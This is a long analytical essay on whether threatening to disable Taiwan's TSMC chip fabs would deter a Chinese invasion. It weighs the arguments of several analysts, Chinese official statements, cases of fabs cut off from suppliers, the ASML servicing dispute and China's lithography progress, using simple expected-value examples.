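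Other research supports parts of the theory. Luck and Meissner's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* uses the arrival of air transport to separate cause from effect. Aviation greatly shortened the effective distance between some countries, by nearly 80 percent in one case, but made little difference to others, such as Germany and Norway, that already had short sea routes. Geography determined which countries gained, so politics cannot explain why trade grew more between some pairs than others. The paper concludes that trade in general lowers the risk of war, whereas Pham and Scholten hold that the kind of trade is what matters. In the mathematical model of trade and diplomatic disputes in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025), reducing trade with a rival can make escalation more likely, because each side has less to lose. That agrees with Pham and Scholten's warning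 about moving production home, although the result depends on the model's assumptions.

Pham and Scholten believe the United States is eroding this deterrent. American export controls push China to develop its own machines and materials, and the more it succeeds, the less it would lose by invading. American subsidies for domestic fabs reduce what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell, and so perhaps its willingness to defend the island. Pham and Scholten recommend narrower export controls with end dates, and new fabs spread among allied countries. They oppose building the entire chain in the United States, but have no objection to a TSMC fab in Arizona, since it would still depend on the same foreign suppliers.

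Pham and Scholten concede that this advice depends on when a war is likely. If the danger is spread over decades, preserving China's dependence is worth more than a temporary technological lead. Someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer the lead, since estimates they cite suggest that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. They also think that the deterrent works best against a full-scale invasion, and that it can cover blockades and other pressure only if governments make clear beforehand which Chinese actions would bring retaliation.

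### A dependence that China could outgrow

McKinney thinks it is dangerous to argue in public that the fabs would stop by themselves. In McKinney's view, such statements "functioned almost as invitations to take TSMC", because they imply that Beijing would capture the buildings and machines intact and that only technical difficulties would remain. McKinney expects Chinese engineers to find a good enough solution with time. They have already done so with DUV machines, which surprised many foreign observers.

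That precedent only partly supports McKinney. Chinese chipmakers had bought their DUV machines legally and could still get foreign service for many of them, so their success shows that they could get more out of working equipment, but not that they could keep it running without outside help. But Pham and Scholten say that the gap is narrowing in some areas, so they and McKinney disagree less about whether it is narrowing than about how much a delay is worth.

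The value of a delay depends on what China would want the fabs for. Suppose that, running normally, they would be worth 10 to China in the first year after an invasion. If their value stayed the same for 20 years, China would lose 50 out of 200, or a quarter, from a five-year stoppage. If their value instead fell by 30 percent a year as the technology aged, China would lose about 83 percent of the total from the same stoppage.

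Chip technology ages quickly, which supports Sacks's argument if China wants the chips that the captured fabs could make. McKinney's objection carries more weight if China wants the knowledge that its engineers could gain by studying the machines. They could start studying them while the fabs stood idle, and an embargo on spare parts would not stop them.

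## The view that chips would not decide Beijing's choice

Other critics think the fabs would have little influence on a Chinese decision about war, however long they could keep running after capture. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued this in a reply to McKinney and Harris published in the Army War College's quarterly in 2022. Roger Cliff, a research professor at the college who studies China's military, assessed both sides on the college's podcast in March 2022 and agreed with Chan on this point.

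### The fabs beside the cost of the war

Chan's main objection, as Cliff summarizes it, is that any war across the strait would do enormous damage to China's economy, and losing the chip industries of Taiwan and the mainland would add only a little to it. Chan was just as skeptical about guerrilla war, because the Chinese government has spent decades crushing popular resistance and would expect to do it again.

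Chan also rejected the reassurance half of the proposal. In repeated polls, the vast majority of people in Taiwan have favored keeping the island's ambiguous status, so Beijing loses almost nothing by waiting. Washington was already giving most of the assurances that McKinney and Harris recommended. They also wanted to avoid an arms race, but Chan replied that China had been building up its forces for 25 years while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan.

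Cliff thought the loss of the fabs would be relatively minor compared with the other economic damage China would suffer in a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth over $600 billion a year, which he put at nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would very probably end that trade. The European Union might also impose an embargo, and fighting in the region would disrupt China's trade with everyone else and the flow of investment and technology into the country.

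The percentage looks somewhat high, since $600 billion was a little over 3 percent of China's roughly $18 trillion economy in 2021. More importantly, sales figures understate what chips are worth to the companies that use them. The Taiwanese chips that China bought in 2021 cost only about a sixth of Cliff's export figure, but a manufacturer that cannot get a $50 processor may lose the sale of a $500 phone. Losing the chips could therefore do nearly as much damage as losing the two export markets.

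The losses from disabling Taiwan's fabs would overlap with the export losses from the war. Suppose a Chinese factory makes 100 phones, of which 40 go to the United States and Japan. Once war has closed those markets, the factory needs chips for only 60 phones, so if the fabs stopped it would lose 60 sales rather than 100. Closed ports and lost customers elsewhere would reduce that number further. Chan and Cliff are therefore probably right that most of the damage would come from the war itself, but neither shows that the rest would be too small to affect Beijing's choice.

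### Symbolic value and the leaders' own power

Cliff had two deeper objections about how Beijing would make the decision. McKinney and Harris treat China as a single rational actor that compares the value of invading with the value of waiting. Cliff replied that governments are groups, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved groups can choose in ways that would be irrational for one person.

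For example, three officials might rank three options differently. The first prefers invasion to blockade and blockade to waiting. The second prefers blockade, then waiting, then invasion, and the third prefers waiting, then invasion, then blockade. Two of the three prefer invasion to blockade, two prefer blockade to waiting, and two prefer waiting to invasion. The group therefore has no settled ranking, so nobody can say how much a threat would have to change to keep it from invading. But the theorem probably matters less in China than in most countries, because Xi Jinping dominates the leadership and does not need to win majority votes.

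Cliff argues, more practically, that leaders put their own power before the national interest. In his account, the legitimacy of Xi and the Communist Party rests partly on rising living standards and partly on restoring China's place in the world, which includes recovering lost territory, above all Taiwan. A leader who seemed to be failing at either could lose power. If China seemed to be losing Taiwan for good, Cliff expected its leaders to accept almost any damage to prevent it.

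Cliff's second objection was that the value of unification was almost entirely symbolic. In 2022 people traveled freely across the strait, and trade and investment were nearly unrestricted, so China already had most of what it could gain materially. It could not station troops on the island, but it had promised not to do so if Taiwan accepted unification voluntarily. The remaining gains were symbolism and a place in history for the leader who achieved unification. Cliff thought no outsider could calculate how much a leader would sacrifice for them.

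China's past wars give this view some support. Beijing did not fight India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 or Vietnam in 1979 to capture an industry. McKinney and Harris themselves describe these conflicts as military successes but political failures. All three were small, though, compared with an invasion of Taiwan.

But concern for power can also make leaders cautious. *The Cross-Strait Game* (2023), an article in a Hong Kong journal, argues that the party has invested so much political capital in unification that a failed attempt could badly damage its legitimacy. It cites Carl Ford, a former head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau, who expects an invasion to harm China whether it wins or loses. Cliff's own account also gives Beijing a reason to take the fab threat seriously, since a chip shortage lasting years would hold down living standards.

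The claim that China already has the material benefits has become less accurate since 2022. American export controls now keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, so owning working fabs would give China chips that it cannot simply buy. Taiwan was also considering tighter controls of its own in the autumn of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026).

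Even so, Cliff did not dismiss the broken nest proposal, because he thought anything that made an attack worse for China could only help. But he thought relying on punishment alone would be foolish. He also disputed the proposal's premise, since he had concluded in a 2015 study that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term. He and Chan both wanted the United States to be able to defeat an invasion. Chan would also have threatened to wear down the rest of China's military, which Cliff considered unnecessary and hugely escalatory.

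### The reply from McKinney and Harris

Harris returned to the subject in *Deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2022), written for the think tank Defense Priorities two months after Cliff's podcast. Its key points argue that several penalties together could outweigh the benefits of invading, and list sanctions, international condemnation and military balancing by China's neighbors. This is a fair answer to Chan, who could call each punishment minor only by considering it separately. But the list does not include the fabs, so it does little to show that they matter to Beijing's decision.

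In December 2024, McKinney responded to the objection that Beijing wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed. He argued that China has not invaded because for 75 years it has had more to lose than to gain, and that the chip industry has become part of that calculation over the past 25 years.

China's 75 years of restraint are good evidence that Beijing would not accept unlimited losses to take Taiwan. But by McKinney's own dates, chips played no part in the first 50 of those years, so the record is weak evidence that they have helped to restrain China. McKinney's argument also does not answer Chan's objection, because Chan can accept that the fabs are part of Beijing's calculation and still say that they are a small part. McKinney himself claims only a marginal improvement.

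### What Chinese sources reveal about the motive

Some critics had also said there was no evidence that Chinese analysts thought about the fabs this way. McKinney offered two examples. The better known is Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, who told a forum in Beijing in May 2022 that China "must get hold of TSMC", in the translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*. Taipei Times' *Chinese action on TSMC advocated by economist* noted that the center is a think tank overseen by China's main economic planning agency. So Chen was close enough to policymakers to be heard, but was not announcing policy.

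Chen's call was also conditional. She said China would have to take back Taiwan if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia, and that seizing TSMC would be part of rebuilding China's supply chains. The Taipei Times pointed out that this scenario was puzzling, since Russia had faced those sanctions only after invading Ukraine. Chen seems to have seen the fabs as a remedy for being cut off by sanctions, rather than as a reason in themselves to go to war.

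She also insisted that China must not let TSMC complete its move to the United States, where it was then reportedly planning six fabs. The move has since gone much further. President Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $265 billion in October 2026, according to Guancha's *Trump Reveals Phone Call with C. C. Wei* (2026), and TSMC was looking at sites in Texas. Beijing has complained but has not used force, which is better evidence than any speech that moving the fabs is not enough to make it attack. However, the sanctions in Chen's scenario have not been imposed.

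McKinney's second example, the columnist Chen Feng, has less authority. In a December 2022 article for the Guancha news site, he called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard" for China's economic transformation. The article's title refers to the quietly rising dawn of peaceful unification. The article shows that a popular writer saw the fabs as a benefit of unification, but it is weak evidence about the reasons for an invasion.

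The Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body that handles relations with the island, has far more authority. Its spokespeople regularly discuss TSMC, usually to accuse Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of giving the company away. Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026) reported that in July 2026 spokesperson Chen Binhua called TSMC's American investment the party's "token of allegiance" to Washington. In October his colleague Zhang Han described the industry's strengths as the common property of the people of Taiwan, whereas Chen Wenling had said that TSMC originally belonged to China.

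None of these statements gives chips as a reason for unification. In late October, a reporter asked Chen Binhua about Trump's complaints that Taiwanese chips had taken over the American market. Chen said only that Beijing's position on Taiwan was consistent and clear, and then criticized the DPP, according to China News Service's *Trump's Latest Remarks on Taiwan* (2026). The office speaks for the government, so this is the official line, but it is weak evidence of private motives. A government that wanted the fabs would have good reason not to say so, and the office is also trying to influence opinion in Taiwan.

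Beijing's complaints may be more informative. In November the spokesperson Zhu Fenglian objected to Taiwan's proposed export controls and said that no blockade could stop China's technological progress. On December 2 she warned that moving advanced production to Texas would hollow out Taiwan's chip industry (Huang and Zhang, 2026, *DPP Authorities Keep "Kneeling to the US and Selling Out Taiwan"*). Beijing evidently cares who can buy Taiwanese chips and where TSMC makes them, though such complaints would be useful against the DPP even if it didn't care.

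In August 2026, Hupan Kanju, a Beijing-based social media account that covers Taiwan, published a commentary on what should happen to TSMC after unification. I-Media's *Who Would Destroy TSMC in Wartime, the US or the CCP?* (2026) summarized it for Taiwanese readers. The commentary recommended guaranteeing the company's autonomy, linking it to the mainland's huge market, and sharing the benefits with smaller firms and ordinary households. The account has no known official standing. Its author clearly sees TSMC as an asset worth keeping, but takes unification as given and considers only how to govern the island afterwards.

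These sources suggest that some people in Beijing would welcome working fabs and that officials dislike losing them to the United States. The sources do not show that the fabs are a leading reason to invade. This is compatible with both Cliff's view and McKinney's more modest claim that chips have some effect on the balance.

### When the threat would change the decision

An invented example shows how a small effect could still be decisive. Suppose Chinese leaders put the political value of taking Taiwan at 100 units and their chance of success at 0.7, and expect the war to do China 70 units of harm whether it wins or loses. Working fabs would add 10 units to the value of winning. Disabled fabs would do China 10 units of harm whether it won or lost, because its industries would run short of chips. Waiting has a value of 0. Invading would then have an expected value of 7 if the fabs kept working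 and −10 if they were disabled, so the leaders would do better to wait if they expected the fabs to be disabled.

With working fabs, invading is worth 0.7 × (100 + 10) − 70 = 7, so China invades. With disabled fabs, it is worth 0.7 × 100 − 70 − 10 = −10, so China waits. The threat prevents a war even though the fabs are worth a tenth as much as the political prize. The result changes if China's losses from the war are much smaller or much larger.

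| Cost of the war | Value of invading, fabs working | Value of invading, fabs disabled | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 10 | Invades either way |
| 70 | 7 | −10 | Invades only if the fabs would work |
| 90 | −13 | −30 | Holds back either way |

Disabling the fabs always lowers the value of invading by 17, of which 7 is denial of gains (a 0.7 chance of a prize worth 10) and 10 is punishment. The threat therefore changes the decision only if Beijing's other losses from the war would be between 60 and 77. If any loss from 30 to 110 were equally likely, the threat would have about a one in five chance of changing the decision.

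That assumes the fabs would otherwise survive the war. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy everything, including the company. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that the fabs would stop anyway, the threat would reduce the value of invading by only 8.5 and would change Beijing's choice about one time in ten. At a war cost of 70, invading would then be worth −1.5 even without the threat, so China would hold back anyway.

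A stronger defense can have the same effect as the threat. Cutting China's chance of success from 70 to about 55 percent would also lower the value of invading from 7 to roughly −10, which helps explain why Chan and Cliff would focus on defeating an invasion. A stronger defense is also more useful when the political stakes are high, because its effect grows with the value Beijing places on taking Taiwan, while the effect of the fab threat stays the same.

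Cliff's worry about a permanent loss of Taiwan changes the value of waiting. If the island declared independence, waiting might be worth −30 to China's leaders instead of 0. Invading would then be the better choice for them even with the fabs disabled, at −10, and the threat would fail.

Export controls also change the numbers. McKinney argues that China would lose less in a war if it could buy fewer Taiwanese chips in peacetime, but would have more reason to seize the fabs if its own substitutes failed. Suppose controls halved the loss to 5 and doubled the prize to 20. The threat would then subtract 19 instead of 17, but most of its effect would come from denying China gains. China would also find it worthwhile to invade for working fabs at any war cost below 84, up from 77.

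### How to tell whether Beijing is near the margin

Forecasts of war do not show whether a threat to the fabs would change Beijing's choice. Ford, the former intelligence official, put the chance that China would choose force below 25 percent even over ten to fifteen years. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argued in 2021 that Chinese leaders had come to see a military campaign as a real possibility. CISAC's *Strait of Emergency?* describes replies from several scholars who disagreed. The threat works on leaders who are nearly undecided, not on those who are determined to invade or would never do it. A forecast of 50 percent may only mean that the forecaster does not know whether China's leaders are determined to invade or would never do it.

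The best evidence of whether chips mattered to Beijing's choice would be a record of its leaders' discussions, showing whether anyone had argued for delay because of the chip supply. Outsiders are unlikely to see one before a war, but they can observe preparations more easily. Large stocks of food and fuel would suggest that Beijing was thinking about the harm a war would do in general. If it also built up large stocks of Taiwanese chips, that would suggest concern about losing the fabs in particular, although export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hoard chips. Training teams to take over the fabs would be harder to explain by anything other than an interest in the fabs.

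Beijing's reactions to news about the fabs could also help, but they are hard to interpret. On May 23, 2024, two days after Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan, China began the exercise around the island that ChinaTalk calls "punishment drills". Taiwan had inaugurated a new president on May 20, and Beijing presented the drills as a response to separatism, so they may not have been meant as defiance of the threat to the fabs.

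A longer record would be more useful. As China's own fabs improve and TSMC builds more capacity abroad, Beijing has less to gain from capturing Taiwan's fabs and less to lose if they stop. If its willingness to risk war changed with these stakes, while the military balance and Taiwanese politics stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that chips affect its decision. Beijing's best-known shows of force have come close to political events, shortly before Taiwan's election in 1996 and shortly after Pelosi's visit in 2022 and the inauguration in 2024. This timing fits Chan's and Cliff's view of what provokes Beijing, but it doesn't show whether the fabs have helped keep it from going further.

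## Whether China could restart captured fabs or replace them

The value of captured fabs to Beijing depends on what it could do with them. An occupying force might only finish the wafers already in the machines, using the chemicals and spare parts left on site. Keeping the fabs running for years would be harder, since China would have to do without the foreign suppliers they rely on. Developing new processes there and keeping pace with chipmakers elsewhere would be harder still. Nobody has captured a leading-edge fab, so the closest evidence comes from plants in China that lost foreign support in peacetime.

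### Plants that lost their suppliers

The quickest collapse was at Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory of computers. It built a $6 billion plant in Jinjiang and hired about 1,000 people. By the autumn of 2018 its pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month, and it planned to make about 60,000. Then the US Justice Department accused it of stealing American technology, and the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the ban, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. Although ASML is Dutch, its people also left within days and abandoned work on a second production line.

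Jinhua also lost most of the engineers sent to help it by United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that had been developing the memory technology with it. UMC had sent about 300, and more than 200 went home, most on UMC's advice, according to a report carried by BusinessDay. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cited a forecast that production would halt by March 2019, about five months after the ban, when imported materials ran out.

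Jinhua survived, but it never became the large memory maker that Beijing wanted. Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, cited a 2022 Nikkei Asia report that Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, had sent engineers to help restart the plant and make logic chips there. Two years later, Han, in *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market*, linked Jinhua to a Chinese expansion in DDR4, an older type of memory. The consultancy Sinolytics, in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*, still finds that Jinhua has made little progress.

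Jinhua was in a weaker position than a captured TSMC fab would be, because it was still learning its process from UMC, whereas TSMC's engineers have run theirs for years. In other respects it had an easier time, since there was no war, trucks still brought chemicals, and the Chinese equipment maker NAURA kept delivering machines. The case is good evidence that suppliers can stop a fab within months without damaging anything, but weaker evidence that a fab with experienced staff would stay stopped.

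Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan did much better. YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. American suppliers withdrew engineers from its plant in October 2022, after new US rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and in December the US put the company on its trade blacklist. It is unclear how far output fell in the following months. According to an article in American Affairs, Chinese secrecy, selective leaks and inexpert commentary have made the country's progress in chips harder than ever to judge from outside.

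But YMTC kept growing. It expects its third fab in Wuhan to begin mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post, estimates that the new capacity could make YMTC the world's third-largest NAND maker, though about half of the new plant is reportedly for DRAM. YMTC had a working process before it lost its American support, and it then had four years of peace in which to adapt. It also makes NAND, which gains capacity mainly by stacking more layers, and this requires good etching and deposition machines rather than EUV. Chinese companies have had more success copying etching and deposition machines than lithography machines, which print the pattern.

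China's leading foundry, SMIC, never received an EUV machine, so it has made 7-nanometer chips by printing several patterns on the same layer with DUV machines, a technique called multi-patterning. For example, if a chip has ten fine layers and a DUV machine needs four passes to print what an EUV machine prints in one, the fab needs 40 passes instead of 10, and every extra pass is another chance to spoil the wafer. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, call the method inefficient and hard to scale, and expect it to become less and less competitive at 5 nanometers and below.

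SMIC's output did not collapse, but the company still had foreign service for its DUV machines. Its success matters for Taiwan because some of TSMC's fabs do not need EUV either. TSMC's first 7-nanometer process, introduced in 2018, used only DUV machines. If China captured the island and every EUV machine failed, it might still get useful chips from those older lines, which Chinese engineers understand much better than EUV lines.

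The most recent case is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electrical goods. It made most of its wafers in Europe and packaged most of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, China blocked exports from the Dongguan plant, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the plant. The Chinese unit said it had enough stock to fill orders until the end of the year, so its output may not have fallen immediately. In April 2026 Bits&Chips reported that the unit was shifting to full local chip production.

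Nexperia's Chinese unit found a way around the split in about six months, but it needed only wafers for simple, old designs that many Chinese fabs can make. The four cases suggest that Chinese plants cope when their staff already know the process and can buy substitutes for whatever the plant has lost. A captured leading-edge TSMC fab would probably meet the first condition if its engineers stayed, but not the second, because it would be short of things that no Chinese company sells.

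### The dispute over servicing machines in China

Jinhua lost ASML's support, but it ran out of materials too soon to show whether its staff could have maintained the machines for years. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, could soon provide a much better test. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment.

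In April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines in China (Fortune, 2024). That restriction may soon become law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act was still attached in late November. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his priority was to get it removed (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). He said that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington "to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

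Sjoerdsma objects mainly to the threat to Dutch sovereignty and European industry. ASML could also lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects that share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines.

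ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, went further in November at an event with Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official. According to Guancha, Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He added that this had already happened to other equipment makers, and that the fabs using their machines were still running. In his view, ASML would lose only its control over the machines, because it learns their condition by servicing them.

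Fouquet's claim is nearly the opposite of what Mark Liu said about TSMC, and Fouquet also has an interest in being believed, since servicing brings in steady income. But Fouquet was talking about DUV machines, some of which use technology more than ten years old, while Liu was talking about whole fabs, including the newest. They could both be right if a skilled outsider can maintain the older machines but not EUV machines.

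*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who cites 30 years in lithography, makes a more detailed case against the ban. China has an estimated 350 immersion machines (the most capable DUV machines, which print through a film of water), worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, local companies such as Shanghai Aishengna could service them and take them apart. @lithos_graphein thinks the data that the machines record about their own operation would be even more valuable. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the fabs that own the machines cannot see it.

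The same engineer argues that continuing to sell China some immersion machines would keep Chinese competitors out, because fabs are reluctant to switch from machines they trust. Nikon of Japan cannot get its immersion machines into advanced fabs, even though the engineer considers them as good as ASML's. This is a fair point about commercial fabs, but a government can order state-backed fabs to use Chinese machines even if those machines work less well. It is also unclear how easily a new service company could read data that the machines' owners cannot read now, since breaking into ASML's software may be a separate and difficult job.

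According to @lithos_graphein, supporters of the ban want to limit China's chip output before it has machines of its own that make the controls useless, and some also expect very powerful AI soon. A ban could limit output for a while even if Fouquet is right about the long run, because a new service industry would need time to learn, and Chinese fabs might make fewer good chips at first. Fouquet's prediction that somebody would take over the servicing doesn't cover how well they would do it.

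The ban would partly test whether China could run captured Taiwanese fabs without ASML. TSMC also uses immersion machines, so technicians who had learned to keep 350 of them going without ASML could help run captured ones. An embargo after an invasion would then do less harm to the older lines. But if Chinese fabs began to fail within a year or two of losing ASML's service, that would greatly strengthen the claim that captured fabs would stop by themselves.

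### China's own lithography machines

China would need captured machines less if it could build its own, but sources disagree about its progress even with DUV. Kuai Keji's *ASML CEO Publicly Pours Cold Water* (2026) says an immersion machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics, for 28-nanometer chips, passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and went into volume production in 2026. @lithos_graphein thinks China will not be able to make the restricted immersion machines even by 2030. The first claim comes from a short news item that gives no evidence, and the second from an anonymous engineer arguing against a bill. Both could also be true, since a machine good enough for 28-nanometer chips could still be unsuitable for the 7-nanometer chips that SMIC makes with ASML's machines.

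EUV is much harder. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, who had studied parts from older machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In January 2026, according to a DIGITIMES headline, ASML's chief executive said China's EUV technology was eight generations behind.

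China might also have obtained one of ASML's EUV machines. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's executives in 2026 that Washington believed one could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any component specially designed for one, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Anonymous officials said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not show any evidence.

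ASML's statement covers only its own shipments, so it does not rule out a sale by somebody else. But ASML also argues that nobody could move an EUV machine unnoticed, let alone run it, without the company knowing, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. If so, a captured machine would not run for long without ASML's servicing either. Proof that a Chinese laboratory had secretly kept one working would therefore weaken the case for relying on embargoes. Since nobody has published such proof, the accusation is a poor reason to think that China can keep a machine running without ASML.

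### The limits of copying an EUV machine

Gilli and colleagues accept that having such a machine, or large parts of one, could help China's engineers understand individual components and some of ASML's design choices. But they argue that it could not give China everything it needs to make and run such machines competitively. Much of the necessary knowledge comes from years of trial and error, especially in getting the parts to work together. A manufacturer also needs suppliers who can make the parts to a consistent standard and people who can maintain the finished machine.

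The machine is hard to copy because thousands of processes inside it depend on one another, and some must stay within tolerances smaller than an atom. Slight errors in temperature, vibration or alignment reduce the share of good chips. Suppose a copy has 1,000 such processes, and each independently stays within its limits 99.9 percent of the time. All of them would be within their limits at once only about 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.999 percent each, the figure would be about 99 percent. Engineers can learn what each part looks like by studying the original, but raising the reliability of each process from 99.9 to 99.999 percent takes a lot of testing.

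The argument is consistent with the report about the Shenzhen prototype, which could produce EUV light but not chips. It is weaker for a government that would accept heavy losses to get the chips it wants, because a copied EUV machine that worked slowly and broke down often might still be better than none.

China would also learn more from a captured fab than from a smuggled machine, because it would have many machines to compare, records of past faults, and perhaps the engineers who use the machines every day. These would fill some of the gaps in operating knowledge that Gilli and colleagues describe. They would help little with manufacturing the machines, because TSMC does not know how to make the mirrors and lasers that ASML buys in Europe. Capturing Taiwan would probably bring forward China's first useful EUV machine, though more likely by a few years than by a decade.

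### Huawei's AI chips

Instead of capturing AI chip production, China could expand its own. Its leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series, which depend heavily on SMIC's fabs. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, would perform one quadrillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision, a common measure for AI work. Nvidia's B200, already on sale then, performs about 4.5 quadrillion. Huawei makes up part of the difference by connecting more chips, which uses more electricity and, more importantly for China, more wafers.

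Huawei does not publish its output. The clearest official estimate is from June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Output has probably risen since. Not all of the earlier chips were Chinese-made, because TSMC had manufactured some Huawei designs for a third party. TechInsights reported on those chips, and Beijing later put the firm on a list of unreliable entities, according to American Affairs.

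To make AI chips, China needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked memory, as well as logic chips. In an article title, the research firm SemiAnalysis names this memory as the bottleneck for Huawei. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, is trying to supply it. Borecraft puts CXMT's capacity at about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and says the company is moving about 60,000 of them to high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the end of 2026. Huawei may also be planning a memory fab in Shenzhen with the manufacturer SwaySure, though nobody has independently confirmed the plan, according to it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push*.

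This makes capturing TSMC's fabs less useful for Chinese AI than it seems. Suppose China could make enough logic chips for 10 AI processors but only enough memory for 6. Capturing fabs that doubled its supply of logic chips would still leave it with 6 processors. Micron makes memory in Taiwan, but its fabs there would face the same embargo as TSMC's. If CXMT's plans succeed, however, memory will limit Huawei less, and extra logic chips will be worth more to Beijing.

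### What China could do with captured fabs

Finishing the wafers already in production would be the easiest task and could be worth more than critics of the fab threat suggest. A hypothetical fab that completes 30,000 wafers a month, each taking three months, holds about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time. These are half done on average, so finishing them would take about six weeks' worth of the fab's normal materials. If an eighth of them carried AI processors, with 30 good ones on each wafer, China would get nearly 340,000 processors, well above Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output in 2025.

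That result is unlikely, because the power would have to stay on, the engineers would have to cooperate soon after an invasion, and China would have to find the memory and packaging to turn the processors into usable AI chips. It would also be a one-time gain of a few hundred thousand processors, which would help China but would hardly be a reason to start a war.

Whether China could keep the fabs running for years probably depends on the type of line. For lines without EUV, Chinese engineers have long experience with similar machines, and a service ban before the war would have given them more practice. Chinese equipment makers can also replace some of the other tools. China would still need Japanese photoresist or a good substitute, but more likely than not it could restart some of these lines within a few years, though with lower output and more defective chips.

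For lines with EUV, China's main hope would be to scrap some captured machines for parts to repair the rest. Suppose China captured 60 machines, each needed one irreplaceable part a year, and each scrapped machine could supply parts for five repairs. China would have to scrap a sixth of its remaining machines every year, and about 24 would still be running after five years. But if the same part failed every time, each scrapped machine could repair only one other. The number of working machines would then halve every year, leaving about two after five years.

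Nobody outside ASML and its customers is likely to know which of these patterns is closer to the truth. Either way, the fabs would decline gradually, giving China some time to find substitutes. A decline over five years is much less reassuring for anyone relying on an embargo than one over a few months, because a captured 2-nanometer line could make a lot of chips in five years.

Advancing beyond the captured processes is the least likely outcome. TSMC's engineers could probably raise the share of good chips on existing lines, and might make small improvements to the process. But each new generation usually needs new machines and new methods, and the companies that sell the machines would be enforcing the embargo. China would have to wait for its own EUV machines. On the more realistic estimate, these will not make their first working chips until about 2030 and will need years more to become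 reliable. By then, chipmakers in the United States, South Korea and Japan would probably be at least one or two generations ahead of the captured fabs.

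## Whether anyone would carry out the threat

China might keep some captured fabs running for years despite an embargo. A threat to disable them would remove that prospect, but only if Beijing believed it. Taiwan's government, the United States, or ASML together with the Dutch government might carry out such a threat. None has publicly committed to doing so, and each would have reasons to hold back if China invaded.

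### Why Beijing might not believe it

The threat is meant to prevent an invasion. Once Chinese troops have landed, it has failed, and carrying it out would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry without making the troops leave. Chinese leaders can work this out in advance and conclude that Taipei is bluffing.

A two-step game makes the problem clearer. Beijing first decides whether to invade. If it does, Taipei then decides whether to destroy the fabs before losing control of them. Beijing's values in the table come from the earlier example in which a war costs China 70.

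| What happens | Value to Taipei | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing does not invade | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing invades, Taipei keeps the fabs | −80 | 7 |
| Beijing invades, Taipei destroys the fabs | −100 | −10 |

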